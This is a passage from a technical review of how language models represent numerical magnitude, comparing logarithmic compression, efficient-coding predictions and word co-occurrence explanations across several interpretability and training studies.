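| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.83 | 0.97 | 1.21 | 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.05 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.14 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 1.33 | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

All six models compressed numbers more than infomax predicts, and three compressed them more than a logarithm would. But Pythia arranged meaningless letter strings in almost the same way as numbers, and Mistral compressed them even more strongly. String length can look like a logarithmic scale because a number gains one digit each time it grows tenfold. A model that registered only the number of digits would have a gap ratio of about 1 in this test. In Llama-3.1-8B, the numbers were not in the right order along the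 main direction.

The result also depends on how the researcher chooses the direction. With partial least squares, the gap ratios ranged from 1.15 to 14.87. This method finds the direction most closely related to the numbers themselves, not their logarithms, so it favours directions on which the spacing is close to linear.

In *Language models encode the value of numbers linearly* (2025), Fangwei Zhu, Damai Dai and Zhifang Sui trained linear probes on models' vectors for addition problems. The probes recovered the numbers better on a linear scale than on a logarithmic one, though recovery was not exact and grew worse for longer numbers. Cacioli reconciles this result with a logarithmic number line by pointing out that a smooth curve is nearly straight over short stretches. This explanation works between 500 and 600, but not between 1 and 1,000, where the slope of a logarithm changes a thousandfold.

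A better explanation is that a probe can combine several parts of the vector. Amit Arnold Levy and Mor Geva found that models represent each digit of a number separately, as a position on a circle of ten points, with 9 next to 0. A probe that can read the digits of 472 can recover its value by adding 4 hundreds, 7 tens and 2 units, without any number line. Marek Kadlčík and colleagues found that different families of models converge on wave-like representations, in which parts of the vector rise and fall regularly as the number grows. A wave that repeats every ten numbers has the same value at 3, 13 and 23, so it carries information about the last digit, as a circle does. These findings don't rule out a compressed number line elsewhere in the same vector.

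When language models rate how similar two numbers are, their ratings depend on the numbers' digits as well as their sizes. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with a logarithmic distance and with edit distance, the fewest characters one must change, add or delete to turn one number into the other. The edit distance between 100 and 200, for example, is 1. Together the two distances explained 73% of the variation in the ratings. Logarithmic distance alone explained 61%, and edit distance alone explained 21%. Replacing the logarithmic distance with a linear one reduced the combined figure to 57%.

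Apart from a tiny correction for zero, their logarithmic distance equals 1 − x/y, where x is the smaller number and y the larger. It is 0.9 for 1 and 10 and 0.999 for 1 and 1,000, whereas the ordinary logarithmic distance is three times as large for the second pair as for the first. The good fit is therefore evidence that the ratings depend on ratios, but not specifically that they are logarithmic.

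### Cacioli's preregistered test

Cacioli's study is the most direct test of the efficient coding prediction. Cacioli registered the hypotheses, analyses and criteria for success before collecting data. The two main models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, and Cacioli later added Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct as an exploratory third. The test used 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, 19 durations from one second to one year, and 14 distances from one metre to 1,000 kilometres.

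Each item appeared in carrier sentences such as "The number 7 is a quantity". Cacioli used representational similarity analysis to compare the distances between the items' vectors with linear and logarithmic predictions. The logarithmic prediction fit better in both main models, for numbers, durations and distances, at all 16 layers in the second half of each network. Its rank correlation with the measured distances ranged from 0.68 to 0.96. The correlation was strongest for Llama's numbers, where it was at least 0.93 at the best layers, while the linear prediction reached at most 0.69. Qwen's correlations were lower, at up to 0.79 in the main layers, but the logarithmic prediction still fit better than the linear one.

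Distances between representations of numbers were just as strongly logarithmic in a version of Llama trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions. The pattern therefore comes from learning to predict text, as it must if the frequency of numbers explains it.

Cacioli also tested several other explanations:

- **Digit count.** Numbers with different digit counts did lie further apart, but this accounted for only 8–15% of the variation in distance, against 55–63% for logarithmic size.
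- **Tokens.** Llama represents almost all of the 26 numbers as single tokens, while Mistral splits all of them into several. Accounting for this made almost no difference to the fit.
- **Token frequency.** Cacioli matched the numbers with 26 nouns of similar probability. Distances between the nouns reflected their meanings and hardly reflected their frequencies.

The noun control makes it unlikely that the pattern arises simply because equally common tokens have similar vectors. The control does not test efficient coding, because that theory concerns how often each value on an ordered scale occurs, and the nouns have no order.

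The results for durations and distances are weaker evidence than those for numbers, because the items used mixed units. Short durations were in seconds or minutes and long ones in larger units, so a model that grouped the items by unit could put them in roughly the right order without representing their sizes. Consistent with this, the vectors for equal magnitudes in different units, such as 120 seconds and 2 minutes, were less similar than those for different magnitudes in the same unit.

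### Why β may not really be 0.01

To estimate β, Cacioli fitted the formula

distance = a + b·|n₁^β − n₂^β|

to the measured distances between pairs of numbers n₁ and n₂. The best value for numbers was about 0.01 in Llama, Mistral and Qwen alike. The difference from the infomax prediction is large. With β = 0.23, the distance from 100 to 1,000 is 2.9 times the distance from 1 to 10. With β = 0.01 it is only 1.05 times as long.

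The paper does not state which values of β the fit allowed. If 0.01 was the lowest, the fit would return it whenever the true best value was zero or negative. That would explain why three models with different training data have the same fitted value. A negative value would mean that the distances level off even faster than a logarithm, as straight-line distances do when a network's curve bends back on itself.

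Cacioli's two measures of distance make such bending more plausible. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two vectors, while cosine distance depends only on the angle between them. For vectors of equal length, cosine distance is proportional to the square of Euclidean distance, so when cosine distance doubles, Euclidean distance grows by only about 41%. The two therefore cannot both be proportional to the logarithm of a ratio. Cacioli reports that the two measures agreed completely on which model fitted best, but this does not show that either gives the true shape of the scale.

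Rank correlations do little to distinguish between the two values of β. If a network encoded seven values from 1 to 1,000, each the same multiple of the one before, with β = 0.23 and no measurement error, its distances would have a rank correlation of 0.91 with the logarithmic prediction. Cacioli's measured correlations, which include error, therefore cannot rule out the infomax value.

The choice of numbers also favours a logarithm over a straight line. Nine of the 26 numbers are below 10, ten are between 10 and 90, and only seven are 100 or above. On a linear scale, 700 and 1,000 are about three times as far apart as 1 and 100. Any model that clearly separates the common small numbers will not match that spacing, whatever the exact form of its compression.

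Cacioli suggests that models compress numbers more than most human senses do because models have no metabolic limits, or because numbers must share space with everything else the model represents. Under infomax, neither suggestion explains the gap between 0.23 and 0.01, because total capacity does not affect the shape of the scale. Either the measured distances do not give the infomax scale, or something other than infomax with an α of 0.77 determines the scale.

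### Steps between neighbouring numbers

Efficient coding makes a prediction about small differences, so the distances between neighbouring numbers matter more than the distance between 1 and 1,000. Cacioli's third main hypothesis was that local precision, defined as 1 divided by the distance between neighbouring items, would fall as the numbers grew. This held for numbers in Llama at 31 of 33 layers. It failed for numbers in Mistral and Qwen, and in both Llama and Mistral when the items were distances, so the hypothesis was unsupported overall.

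The test could not have settled much in either case. Its definition of precision conflicts with the usual one, in which a larger distance between neighbours means higher precision. Its neighbours were also adjacent entries in Cacioli's list, not always consecutive whole numbers, so 2 follows 1 but 1,000 follows 700. Even a perfectly logarithmic scale would give a rank correlation of only about −0.09 between the precision measure and position in this list, so a logarithmic network could easily fail the test.

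Cacioli also adjusted the measure for the size of each logarithmic step and found that the adjusted measure was nearly constant, as a logarithmic scale requires. But the logarithmic steps in the list have almost no overall trend, so a network that represented all 25 steps as equally long would give nearly the same result.

*Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026), a follow-up, used more closely spaced numbers and six models of 3.8 to 9.2 billion parameters. Among the numbers from 4 to 20, the step from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times as long as the average of the others, although a logarithm predicts a step of about average length. Adding a fixed extra distance for every pair on opposite sides of 10 improved the fit in every model. The effect was larger around 100. For numbers from 70 to 130, the highest rank correlation between logarithmic distance alone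 and measured distance ranged from 0.14 to 0.44 across models. Logarithmic size therefore describes the distance between 7 and 700 much better than the distance between 90 and 110.

Cacioli attributes the jumps at 10 and 100 to the change in the number of digits. There was little or no comparable effect at 15 or 150, and invented words in a stated order produced only a weak one. Infomax could also explain the jumps, because 10 and 100 are round numbers and probably much more common than their neighbours. Under infomax, an unusually common value stretches the scale around it, which increases the distance between any two numbers on opposite sides of it, as Cacioli found. Measuring the step from 49 to 50 would help to distinguish the two explanations, since 50 is a round number but has the same number of digits as 49.

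Discrimination also depends on noise. Cacioli estimated noise from variation across sentences and found that it shrank slightly as numbers grew, and that it was almost constant after removing the average effect of each sentence. In animals' estimates of magnitude, noise grows in proportion to the magnitude, so Cacioli concluded that the models share the geometry of biological systems but not their noise. Weber's law can arise from a linear scale with growing noise or a logarithmic scale with constant noise, and Cacioli's comparison mixes up the two. On a logarithmic scale, noise proportional to the magnitude s would make thresholds grow as s², so the logarithmic account needs nearly constant noise, as Cacioli found.

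Common numbers varied more, and the variation followed number frequency closely, with a rank correlation of about 0.84. Cacioli suggests this is because common numbers appear in more diverse contexts. If later layers treat this variation as noise, it slightly offsets the advantage of common numbers.

### From geometry to answers

Cacioli asked models which of two quantities was larger when the quantities were written in different ways, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". A logarithmic arrangement of the models' vectors did not guarantee that their answers depended on the ratio between the quantities.

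| Result | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on numbers | 78.5% | 74.8% | 83.9% |
| Better predictor of accuracy | Ratio | Difference | Ratio |
| Estimated Weber fraction | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| Correct on durations | 47.9% | 47.1% | Not tested |
| Correct on distances | 49.7% | 50.0% | Not tested |

The registered criterion required both main models to show ratio dependence, so the hypothesis failed. Cacioli notes that the Weber fractions for Llama and Qwen fall within the human range of 0.10 to 0.25, but the estimates are very uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.04 to 0.36 for Llama and 0.04 to 1.53 for Qwen.

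Llama's accuracy also does not follow the curve that a human-like Weber fraction implies. Suppose a Weber fraction of 0.20 means 75% correct answers when one number is 20% larger than the other. With constant noise on a logarithmic scale, accuracy should then be about 57% when the larger number is 1.05 times the smaller, and almost perfect when it is three times the smaller. Llama scored 75% and 89%, respectively. The ratio affected its accuracy, but much of its success and many of its errors must have had other causes, such as misreading an expression.

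The models may still be able to compare durations and distances despite performing at chance on them, because the task also required them to convert units. Cacioli's registered plan was to switch to a single unit if different units gave dissimilar vectors. The vectors were dissimilar, but Cacioli did not run the single-unit version.

Mistral can compare written numbers, but some wordings of the question prevent it from doing so. In one of Cacioli's tests, it scored 50% on pairs of ordinary digits, always preferring the same option, and Cacioli took this as a sign that the model lacked a working readout for comparison. But it did almost perfectly on digit comparisons in another experiment in the same paper, and scored at least 99.9% in the follow-up.

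In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) found a similar gap when they mixed notations, as in "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" Seven open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered only 50–70% of these questions correctly, even though they compared numbers perfectly when both were in the same notation. A linear probe on the same models' vectors identified the larger number 93–99% of the time. The larger model GPT-4.1 answered 94% correctly, but its vectors are not public.

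Another probe recovered the logarithm of each number. At its best layer in Mistral, the typical error was about 2.3% of the number in artificial prompts and 19% in scientific papers. In most models, the probe was too imprecise to compare numbers that were close in ratio, and it did no better than chance when they differed by less than about 15%. This pattern resembles Weber's law but may partly reflect how Yuchi and colleagues trained the probe. They minimised errors in the logarithm, which favours errors of similar relative size. The result shows that logarithmic size can be read from the vectors, but not whether the models use it.

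Similarity in spelling can also lead to wrong answers. In one test by Marjieh and colleagues, a model had to choose which of two concentrations, 685 or 791 parts per million, was closer to a target of 785. 685 shares more digits with the target, but 791 is much closer in value. On problems of this kind, Llama-3.1-8B chose the option with the more similar spelling 37% of the time, Llama-3.1-70B 11% and GPT-4o 0.02%. With five-digit numbers, the error rates rose to 47%, 19% and 0.4%.

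### Which layers affect the answer

To find out whether models use their number line, Cacioli shifted Llama's vectors along the direction that best predicted logarithmic size and measured how its answers changed. The registered version used ordinary digits, which the models already handled almost perfectly, so there was little room to detect an effect. Cacioli then repeated the test with numbers in mixed formats.

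At layer 5, where the logarithmic pattern was still modest, the shift changed the probability of an answer by 0.028 on average, about four times the effect of shifts in random directions. At layer 23, where the pattern was clearest, the shift had only 1.22 times the effect of a random one. The paper gives two values for the size of this later effect, 0.011 in the discussion and 0.001 in the table of results. The ratio of 1.22 is consistent with the discussion, which gives 0.009 for random directions. With either value, the shift at layer 23 had little effect specific to the number direction, but the drop from layer 5 was about 2.5-fold if the effect was 0.011 and 28-fold if it was 0.001.

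In Mistral the contrast was less clear. The number direction had 2.9 times the effect of random directions at an early layer and 2.3 times at a late one, although its effect was much smaller at the late layer. The follow-up found the same early effect in Llama for a direction that separates one-digit from two-digit numbers.

A late shift may fail because few layers remain to act on it, or because other parts of the model have already used the number. Cacioli also points out that the test covers only one straight direction, which 26 numbers cannot determine uniquely in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Yuchi and colleagues provide some independent evidence that early layers matter. Across their seven models, probes of the first three layers worked better in the models that answered more accurately.

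The number line therefore correlates most strongly with a logarithmic scale in layers where it had little measured influence on comparisons. This matters for efficient coding because a scale can limit how well a model tells numbers apart only if later processing depends on it.

### The same digits in different contexts

*The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) tested whether a model's number scale stays the same from one sentence to another, as it should if training frequencies alone fixed it. The study used the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences about quantity, comparison, arithmetic, order and other properties. It examined BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5-7B and a version of Qwen further trained on mathematics.

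The mathematical model represented numbers along mostly different directions in different tasks. The main directions for one task typically captured less than 20% of the variation in another, although the relations between the numbers remained similar. In all tasks about magnitude, numbers that were closer in value had more similar vectors. The size effect, in which larger numbers are more alike than smaller numbers the same distance apart, was less consistent. It appeared in sentences about a "greater" number or the number after another, but not in those about a "smaller" number or the number before. Since compression produces the size effect, the same training frequencies seem to allow different amounts of compression in different contexts. However, Hu and colleagues tested only nine numbers, and cosine similarity measures spacing only indirectly.

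In a larger test, Li, Yang and colleagues (*The Other Mind*) asked 12 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and open models with up to 72 billion parameters, to rate the similarity of pairs of values between 1525 and 2524. When the prompt called the values numbers, logarithmic distance predicted most models' ratings best. However, the study compared it only with edit distance and distance from the present year, not with a linear scale. A logarithm is also hard to tell from a straight line over this range, because its slope falls by only about 40%.

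When the prompt described the same digits as years, most models' ratings fitted a different scale, centred on 2025. The further two years were from 2025, in either direction, the more similar the models rated them, and this pattern was clearer in larger models. The models also rated future years as more similar to each other than past years.

Efficient coding could explain both patterns if writers mention recent years most often and future years least often. Li and colleagues did not count how often each year appears, but they found a similar non-linear arrangement of years in separate models that turn text into vectors. They attribute this arrangement to the structure of the training text, which includes both how often years appear and the contexts they appear in.

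## Word co-occurrence as a rival source of representational geometry

Efficient coding starts from the input distribution, which for text means how often each number or year appears. According to a rival theory, co-occurrence statistics, which record how often two words appear near each other, are enough to make a model's representations of the months form a circle and those of the years lie along a curve. If representations of numbers arise in the same way, the greater frequency of small numbers may not be the reason language models compress large ones.

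### Frequency and co-occurrence

Suppose a collection has 10,000 passages, of which 100 mention January, 100 mention February and 400 mention August. If the months were scattered at random, January and February would appear together in 100 × 100 / 10,000 = 1 passage on average, and each would appear with August in 4. The table compares these numbers with invented counts.

| Pair | Shared passages | Expected by chance | Ratio | M |
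|---|---|---|---|---|
| January and February | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1.00 |
| January and August | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| February and August | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | −0.67 |

January shares more passages with August than with February, but only because August is so common. Relative to chance, January is more strongly associated with February. If writers mention August twice as often but in the same kinds of passage, August shares 8 passages with January and 4 with February. The counts expected by chance also double, so the ratio of observed to expected counts, which is the normalised co-occurrence, stays the same for every pair even though the input distribution has changed.

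The last column is the measure that Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) use in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*:

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i·P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i·P_j)

Here P_i is the frequency of word i, and P_ij is how often words i and j appear near each other. M lies between −2 and 2, and is 0 when two words co-occur as often as they would by chance. For moderate values, it is close to the logarithm of the ratio in the table, which linguists call pointwise mutual information.

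The theory applies most directly to word-embedding models such as word2vec, which give each word the same vector in every sentence. Training pulls together the vectors of words that appear near each other and pushes unrelated ones apart. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) credits Levy and Goldberg (2014) with linking this procedure to the pointwise mutual information matrix. In Karkada and colleagues' version, training adjusts the vectors so that their dot products match M as closely as possible. (The dot product of two vectors is large when both are long and point the same way.) The vectors can match M exactly if they have enough dimensions and M has no negative components. With only d dimensions, they keep the d strongest components, the patterns across words that account for most of M.

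### Why months form a circle and years a curve

Karkada and colleagues assume that how often the names of two months appear together, relative to chance, depends only on the time between the months. January and February should then appear together as often, relative to chance, as November and December. Moving every month forward by one leaves the matrix of these co-occurrences unchanged, and the components of a matrix with this symmetry are waves.

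The slowest wave completes one cycle per year. Using its sine and cosine versions as coordinates places each month 30 degrees further round a circle than the last. The next pair of waves completes two cycles per year and bends the circle into a saddle shape.

The strength of each wave depends on the co-occurrence kernel, the function C that gives the value of M for each interval. In Wikipedia, an exponential kernel fits both months and years well:

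C(Δ) = exp(−Δ/σ)

where Δ is the interval and σ sets how slowly the association fades. (For months, the kernel also adds the same month in earlier and later years.) A wave with wavenumber k, which is proportional to its number of cycles, then has amplitude

√(2σ / (1 + σ²k²))

Slow waves are therefore the strongest. Among fast waves, doubling the number of cycles roughly halves the amplitude. A plot of the two strongest components shows a plain circle, and the ripples appear only when the plot includes weaker components.

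Years do not wrap around, so their waves need not complete a whole number of cycles. They form an open, rippled curve, similar to the one Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to track its character count. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes for months and for the years 1700 to 2020 in word embeddings trained on 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia and in the internal vectors of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The theory predicted the relative strength of the waves better than their absolute strength, probably because M does have negative components in real text.

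In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) repeated the month analysis on a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia. The interval between two months explained 87% of the variation in their co-occurrence. The predicted and learned positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the labels were shuffled. Storan and colleagues extend the theory to other kinds of symmetry but warn that many families of words will have none.

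### What a logarithmic number line would require

The formula for M has a consequence for efficient coding that Karkada and colleagues do not draw. At full dimension, the distances between vectors depend only on M, which divides out the frequencies of individual words. If the symmetry holds, only the kernel matters. This implies that a text where small numbers are very common and one where all numbers are equally common would produce the same arrangement, as long as each pair of numbers co-occurred at the same rate relative to chance in both.

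If the co-occurrence of two numbers depended on their difference, their vectors would be evenly spaced along the curve. Logarithmic spacing requires co-occurrence to depend on their ratio, so that 10 and 20 appear together more often than chance by the same factor as 100 and 200. The same theory then applies with log s in place of s, whatever the input-frequency exponent α. No one seems to have published a measurement of whether numbers in text behave this way. This behavior is plausible for prices or populations, which writers tend to compare with others of similar size, but less plausible for page numbers or sports scores.

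Storan and colleagues measured dependence on ratios in music. Transposing a piece multiplies all its frequencies by the same factor, so the ratios between them stay the same. In counts of neighbouring chords from 371 chorales by Bach, a model in which transposition makes no difference explained 83% of the variation in co-occurrence. The learned vectors formed the circles that the theory predicts. However, composers work with a scale that is already logarithmic in frequency, so we cannot infer from this result what to expect of numbers.

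If number co-occurrence does depend on ratios, one reason might be that writers perceive numbers by ratio. A language model could then learn a logarithmic scale from people's descriptions of the world, without any pressure to use its capacity efficiently.

Psychologists have a similar dispute over written digits. *The Source of the Symbolic Numerical Distance and Size Effects* proposes that people store numbers as separate nodes in a network, and that the strength of the links between nodes produces the distance effect. In an experiment reported in *Linguistic experiential priors account for notation-dependent numerical representations*, people learned new symbols for 1 to 3 and 7 to 9 but none for 4 to 6. They compared the symbols for 3 and 7 as quickly and accurately as those for consecutive numbers. This suggests that recently learned relations between symbols can override the numerical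 distance between them.

### Removing the co-occurrences between months

The circle of months might seem to depend on how often months appear together. Karkada and colleagues tested this by setting M to zero for every pair of months, as if months co-occurred only by chance. They left the rest of the matrix intact, with its 25,000 words, and calculated vectors of 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products closely matched the co-occurrences that the researchers had removed. (They left May out of the analysis because it is also a verb.)

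Other words also carry information about the order of the months. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. The time of year therefore affects a large part of the co-occurrence matrix, and setting the month-month entries to zero, at most 144 of 625 million, hardly changes the strongest components. Karkada and colleagues confirmed this with a much smaller matrix containing only the months and ten seasonal words. The months came out in the right order even without any month-month co-occurrences. The number words "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, did not restore the order.

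This result depends on the limit on dimensions. If the vectors could match every entry of M exactly, they would reproduce the zeros and lose the circle. With 1,000 dimensions, the vectors keep only the broad patterns, which restore the missing entries.

Experiments that alter only number tokens face the same problem, because words such as "dozens", "million", "crowd" and "kilometres" also carry information about magnitude. If researchers separated all numbers from one another and the number line remained, they could not rule out co-occurrence, because the surrounding words might have preserved the number line. Changing the frequencies of numbers also gives ambiguous results if it changes their contexts.

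### Altering the numbers in training text

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, came closest to separating the two influences for numbers. They trained language models with 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of web text and changed how numbers appeared in it. For each number from 0 to 999, they tested whether a linear probe could identify the last digit from the number's vector. The scores in the table are Cohen's κ, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

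| Training text | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Original | 85.4 |
| At most eight number tokens in each sequence | 77.2 |
| At most one number token in each sequence | 45.0 |
| Numbers exchanged between sequences | 28.8 |
| Every number replaced by a random draw from the overall distribution | About 0 |

When each sequence contains only one number, the model never processes two numbers together, yet it still learns a good deal about last digits. As with the months, the surrounding words carry part of the structure. Replacing the numbers at random preserves the frequency of every number but removes any link between a number and its context, and the probe fails.

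Frequency still affected the random-replacement model. Its vectors had strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10, much like those of the original model. The frequencies of numbers in the text have the same periods, as one would expect if round numbers are common. Frequency can therefore shape a real language model's vectors even when all numbers share the same contexts, contrary to a strict reading of the formula for M. The inference that frequency does not affect the vectors holds for the idealised embedding model, but only partly for language models.

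The type of network also mattered. Trained on the same original text, an LSTM, an older kind of language model, had even stronger waves than the transformer, but the probe could not identify last digits from its number vectors. Fu and colleagues suggest that these vectors captured little beyond frequency. Their tests concerned digits, not size, so they do not show which influence compresses large numbers.

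### Whether years are evenly spaced

The simplest version of the symmetry theory predicts even spacing for years, because a ten-year interval has the same effect anywhere in history. Modell and colleagues tested this with GPT-2's vectors for 1900 to 1999. They prove that if the similarity of nearby vectors depends smoothly on the distance between the concepts, path length along the curve the vectors trace is proportional to that distance. Evenly spaced years should then be evenly spaced along the curve.

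It did not. The steps were longer for recent years, so Modell and colleagues tried a scale based on

log(2019 − year)

where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release. Distances on this scale had a correlation of 0.99 with path lengths along the curve. On such a scale, the step from one year to the next is about six times as long in 1999 as in 1900, and half the curve's length covers the years after 1970. For dates within a year, by contrast, even spacing round a circle fitted the vectors of a separate text-embedding model well, with a correlation of 0.97.

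The result for years is evidence against even spacing, but either frequency or co-occurrence could explain it. Infomax would produce this logarithmic scale if the frequency of a year in the training text were proportional to 1/(2019 − year). Co-occurrence would produce it if the association between two years depended on the ratio of their ages in 2019. For example, 1989 and 1999, aged 30 and 20, would be as strongly associated as 1929 and 1959, aged 90 and 60. Modell and colleagues measured neither the frequencies nor the associations, and they chose the logarithmic scale only after even spacing had failed.

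Karkada and colleagues also found that the symmetry for years is imperfect. The curve from Wikipedia has kinks at the two world wars, which they attribute to the many articles about those years. The kinks do not distinguish between the theories either, because such articles make the war years both more frequent and more likely to appear together.

Li and colleagues fitted a scale centred on 2025 to language models' ratings of years, and this scale is also logarithmic. On it, the distance between two years on the same side of 2025 is the difference between the logarithms of how far each is from 2025, and for years on opposite sides it is the sum. The scale predicted ratings better than the two alternatives in six of the 12 models, but its R² was never higher than 0.63.

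One of those alternatives, the ordinary logarithm of the year, is nearly linear over the range 1525 to 2524, so it can stand in for even spacing. For GPT-4o, its R² was 0.45, compared with 0.54 for the scale centred on 2025. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the ordinary logarithm had the higher R², 0.48 compared with 0.45.

A better fit for the centred scale does not establish logarithmic compression. Adding the logarithms puts almost any past year far from almost any future year. By this measure, 2020 and 2030 are further apart than 1925 and 2015. Across all pairs in the range, about 94% of the variation in the measure comes from whether the two years are on the same side of 2025, so a model that only divided years into past and future would fit the measure very well.

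The evidence from individual neurons avoids this problem because Li and colleagues analysed past and future separately. For past years, the logarithm of the distance from 2025 explained 76% of the variation in the average activity of selected neurons in one layer of Qwen2.5-72B. But this was the layer with the best fit, and the researchers did not fit a straight line for comparison.

Li and colleagues' maps of years in three text-embedding models also show distant years crowded together at both ends. The crowding could be partly an effect of drawing the maps in few dimensions. In the theory of Karkada and colleagues, an evenly spaced series also looks compressed at its ends when only the strongest wave components are kept. If two are kept and σ is half the length of the series, the steps at the ends are less than half as long as those in the middle. The middle of Li and colleagues' range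 is 2024.5, so this effect would be centred almost exactly on their reference point. It could not explain the result for GPT-2, where the steps were short only at the early end.

### Limited dimensions as a capacity limit

Language models have fewer dimensions than tokens. Gemma 2 2B has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and vectors of 2,304 numbers, so its token vectors can keep less than 1% of the possible components. Storan and colleagues note that an embedding with too few dimensions loses the weakest components. This is a capacity limit, and keeping the components that reduce the error most is a form of efficient coding, so the two theories are compatible in the broad sense.

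In the idealised embedding model, the error counts every pair of words equally, however rare they are, so the limit does not by itself give common values more precision. A component becomes strong when many different words share it, as with the seasons, rather than when a few words occur very often.

Such a limit could produce Weber's law without the usual input distribution. If the co-occurrence of numbers depends on their ratio, the components are waves along a logarithmic scale. Dropping the highest-frequency waves blurs together numbers that differ by less than some ratio, and keeping fewer dimensions makes that ratio larger. The scale is logarithmic because the kernel depends on ratios; a kernel that depended on differences would blur together numbers that differ by less than a fixed amount.

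Frequency can still affect how real language models represent numbers through training. As in the image networks, common inputs contribute more to the total error, so gradient descent favors representing common numbers precisely, even if co-occurrence has already determined the order of the numbers and the general shape of the curve.

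## What evidence would show that input distributions determine an encoding

The weakest claim is that input distributions and encodings are correlated, so that where small numbers are common, the internal scale spaces them farther apart. Supporting this only requires measuring frequencies and spacing in the same system. Studies of trained language models have found this correlation, but Cacioli acknowledges that showing a causal link would require training on manipulated distributions.

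A stronger claim is that changing the distribution changes the encoding. Testing this requires varying only the input frequencies, with enough training runs to rule out chance. In the best example so far, Benjamin and colleagues shifted the colours of a network's training images, and the network's sensitivity to hue shifted as a result.

A still stronger claim is that the change takes the predicted form. Almost any theory in which frequency matters predicts more precision for common values, so comparing one skewed distribution with one even distribution cannot distinguish between these theories. Testing the claim requires several distributions, with the expected scale for each calculated in advance.

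Efficient coding requires a capacity limit and an objective as well as an input distribution, so it does not support the strongest claim, that the distribution alone determines an encoding. A more defensible claim is that, once the limit and the objective are fixed, input frequencies alone determine the shape of the scale, whatever the architecture, the tokeniser or the words around each number. To show this, researchers would have to vary all three and find that the shape stayed the same. Early evidence is against it, since the networks that Benjamin and colleagues retrained on rotated photographs kept part of their old bias.

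### Why accuracy is not geometry

Much of the evidence linking number frequency to language models concerns the accuracy of their answers. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of GPT-J-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model whose training text is public. The researchers showed the model a few solved problems, asked it for products such as 23 times 18, and counted how often each number occurs in the training text. Their "performance gap" is the accuracy for the most common tenth of first operands minus the accuracy for the least common tenth. With two solved examples, the model got 35.9% of multiplications right, and the gap was 77.6 percentage points. For addition, accuracy was 88.2% and the gap was 16.8 points.

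Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim and recommend experiments that intervene during training. All the first operands were below 100. The common numbers in that range tend to be small or round, which can also make them easier to multiply, as 10 is easier than 97.

Even a causal effect on accuracy would be weak evidence about how the model spaces magnitudes. The multiplication gap grew to 89.9 points when Razeghi and colleagues counted how often the first operand and the correct answer occur within five words of each other. We would expect this if the model had memorised products, which does not require a number line. Accuracy also differed by more than 20 points between problems with 23 and problems with 24. These numbers are close together on any smooth scale, so the spacing of magnitudes can hardly explain the difference.

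When the model converted decades to years with two solved examples in the prompt, the gap between common and rare numbers was 38.8 points. With eight examples, the gap was zero and the model was almost always right. Adding examples does not change the model's weights or the vectors with which it starts processing each number, so the gap must have come from how the model used those vectors.

A model's accuracy in arithmetic depends partly on how it represents numbers. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, designed a probe for the wave patterns in number vectors and recovered the numbers almost perfectly. The precision of the vectors, as measured by this probe, explained a large part of the models' errors in elementary arithmetic, and aligning the vectors more closely with the pattern reduced those errors.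 But a good fit to a wave pattern doesn't necessarily show how far apart the vectors for 7 and 700 are.

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) comes closer to geometry by scoring how nearly linear a model's internal representation is for relations such as that between a company and its chief executive. This evidence is also correlational. The score correlated more strongly with how often the two terms occur together (0.82) than with the frequencies of the individual terms (0.66 and 0.59).

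### Experiments that changed the frequencies

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths ran the closest existing experiment in *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024). They trained small language models, with 10 million parameters, only on arithmetic, using a million equations containing values from 0 to 300. All values were equally common in one dataset, while in another the frequency of a value s fell as s^−0.945, which resembles the distribution of debits from UK bank accounts. After training on the skewed data, the models' vectors for positive values lay on a curve that flattened as the values grew. The curve was less distorted after training on equally common values.

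This supports the claim that changing the distribution changes the encoding, though Zhu and colleagues also changed the distribution of the probabilities in the equations. However, the encoding did not have the form that infomax predicts. Under infomax, an input-frequency exponent α of 0.945 should give a compression exponent β of about 0.055, but the best-fitting curve had an exponent of 0.42. When the value grows tenfold, steps along that curve become about 3.8 times smaller, whereas infomax predicts 8.8 times smaller. The comparison is rough, because Zhu and colleagues reduced the distances between vectors to a single dimension and found breaks in the resulting curve.

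They also trained a model on equations with the same skewed values but a random plus or minus sign on each answer. Its curves were less distorted too. The skewed inputs were therefore not enough to produce the full effect, which depended on what the model had to predict.

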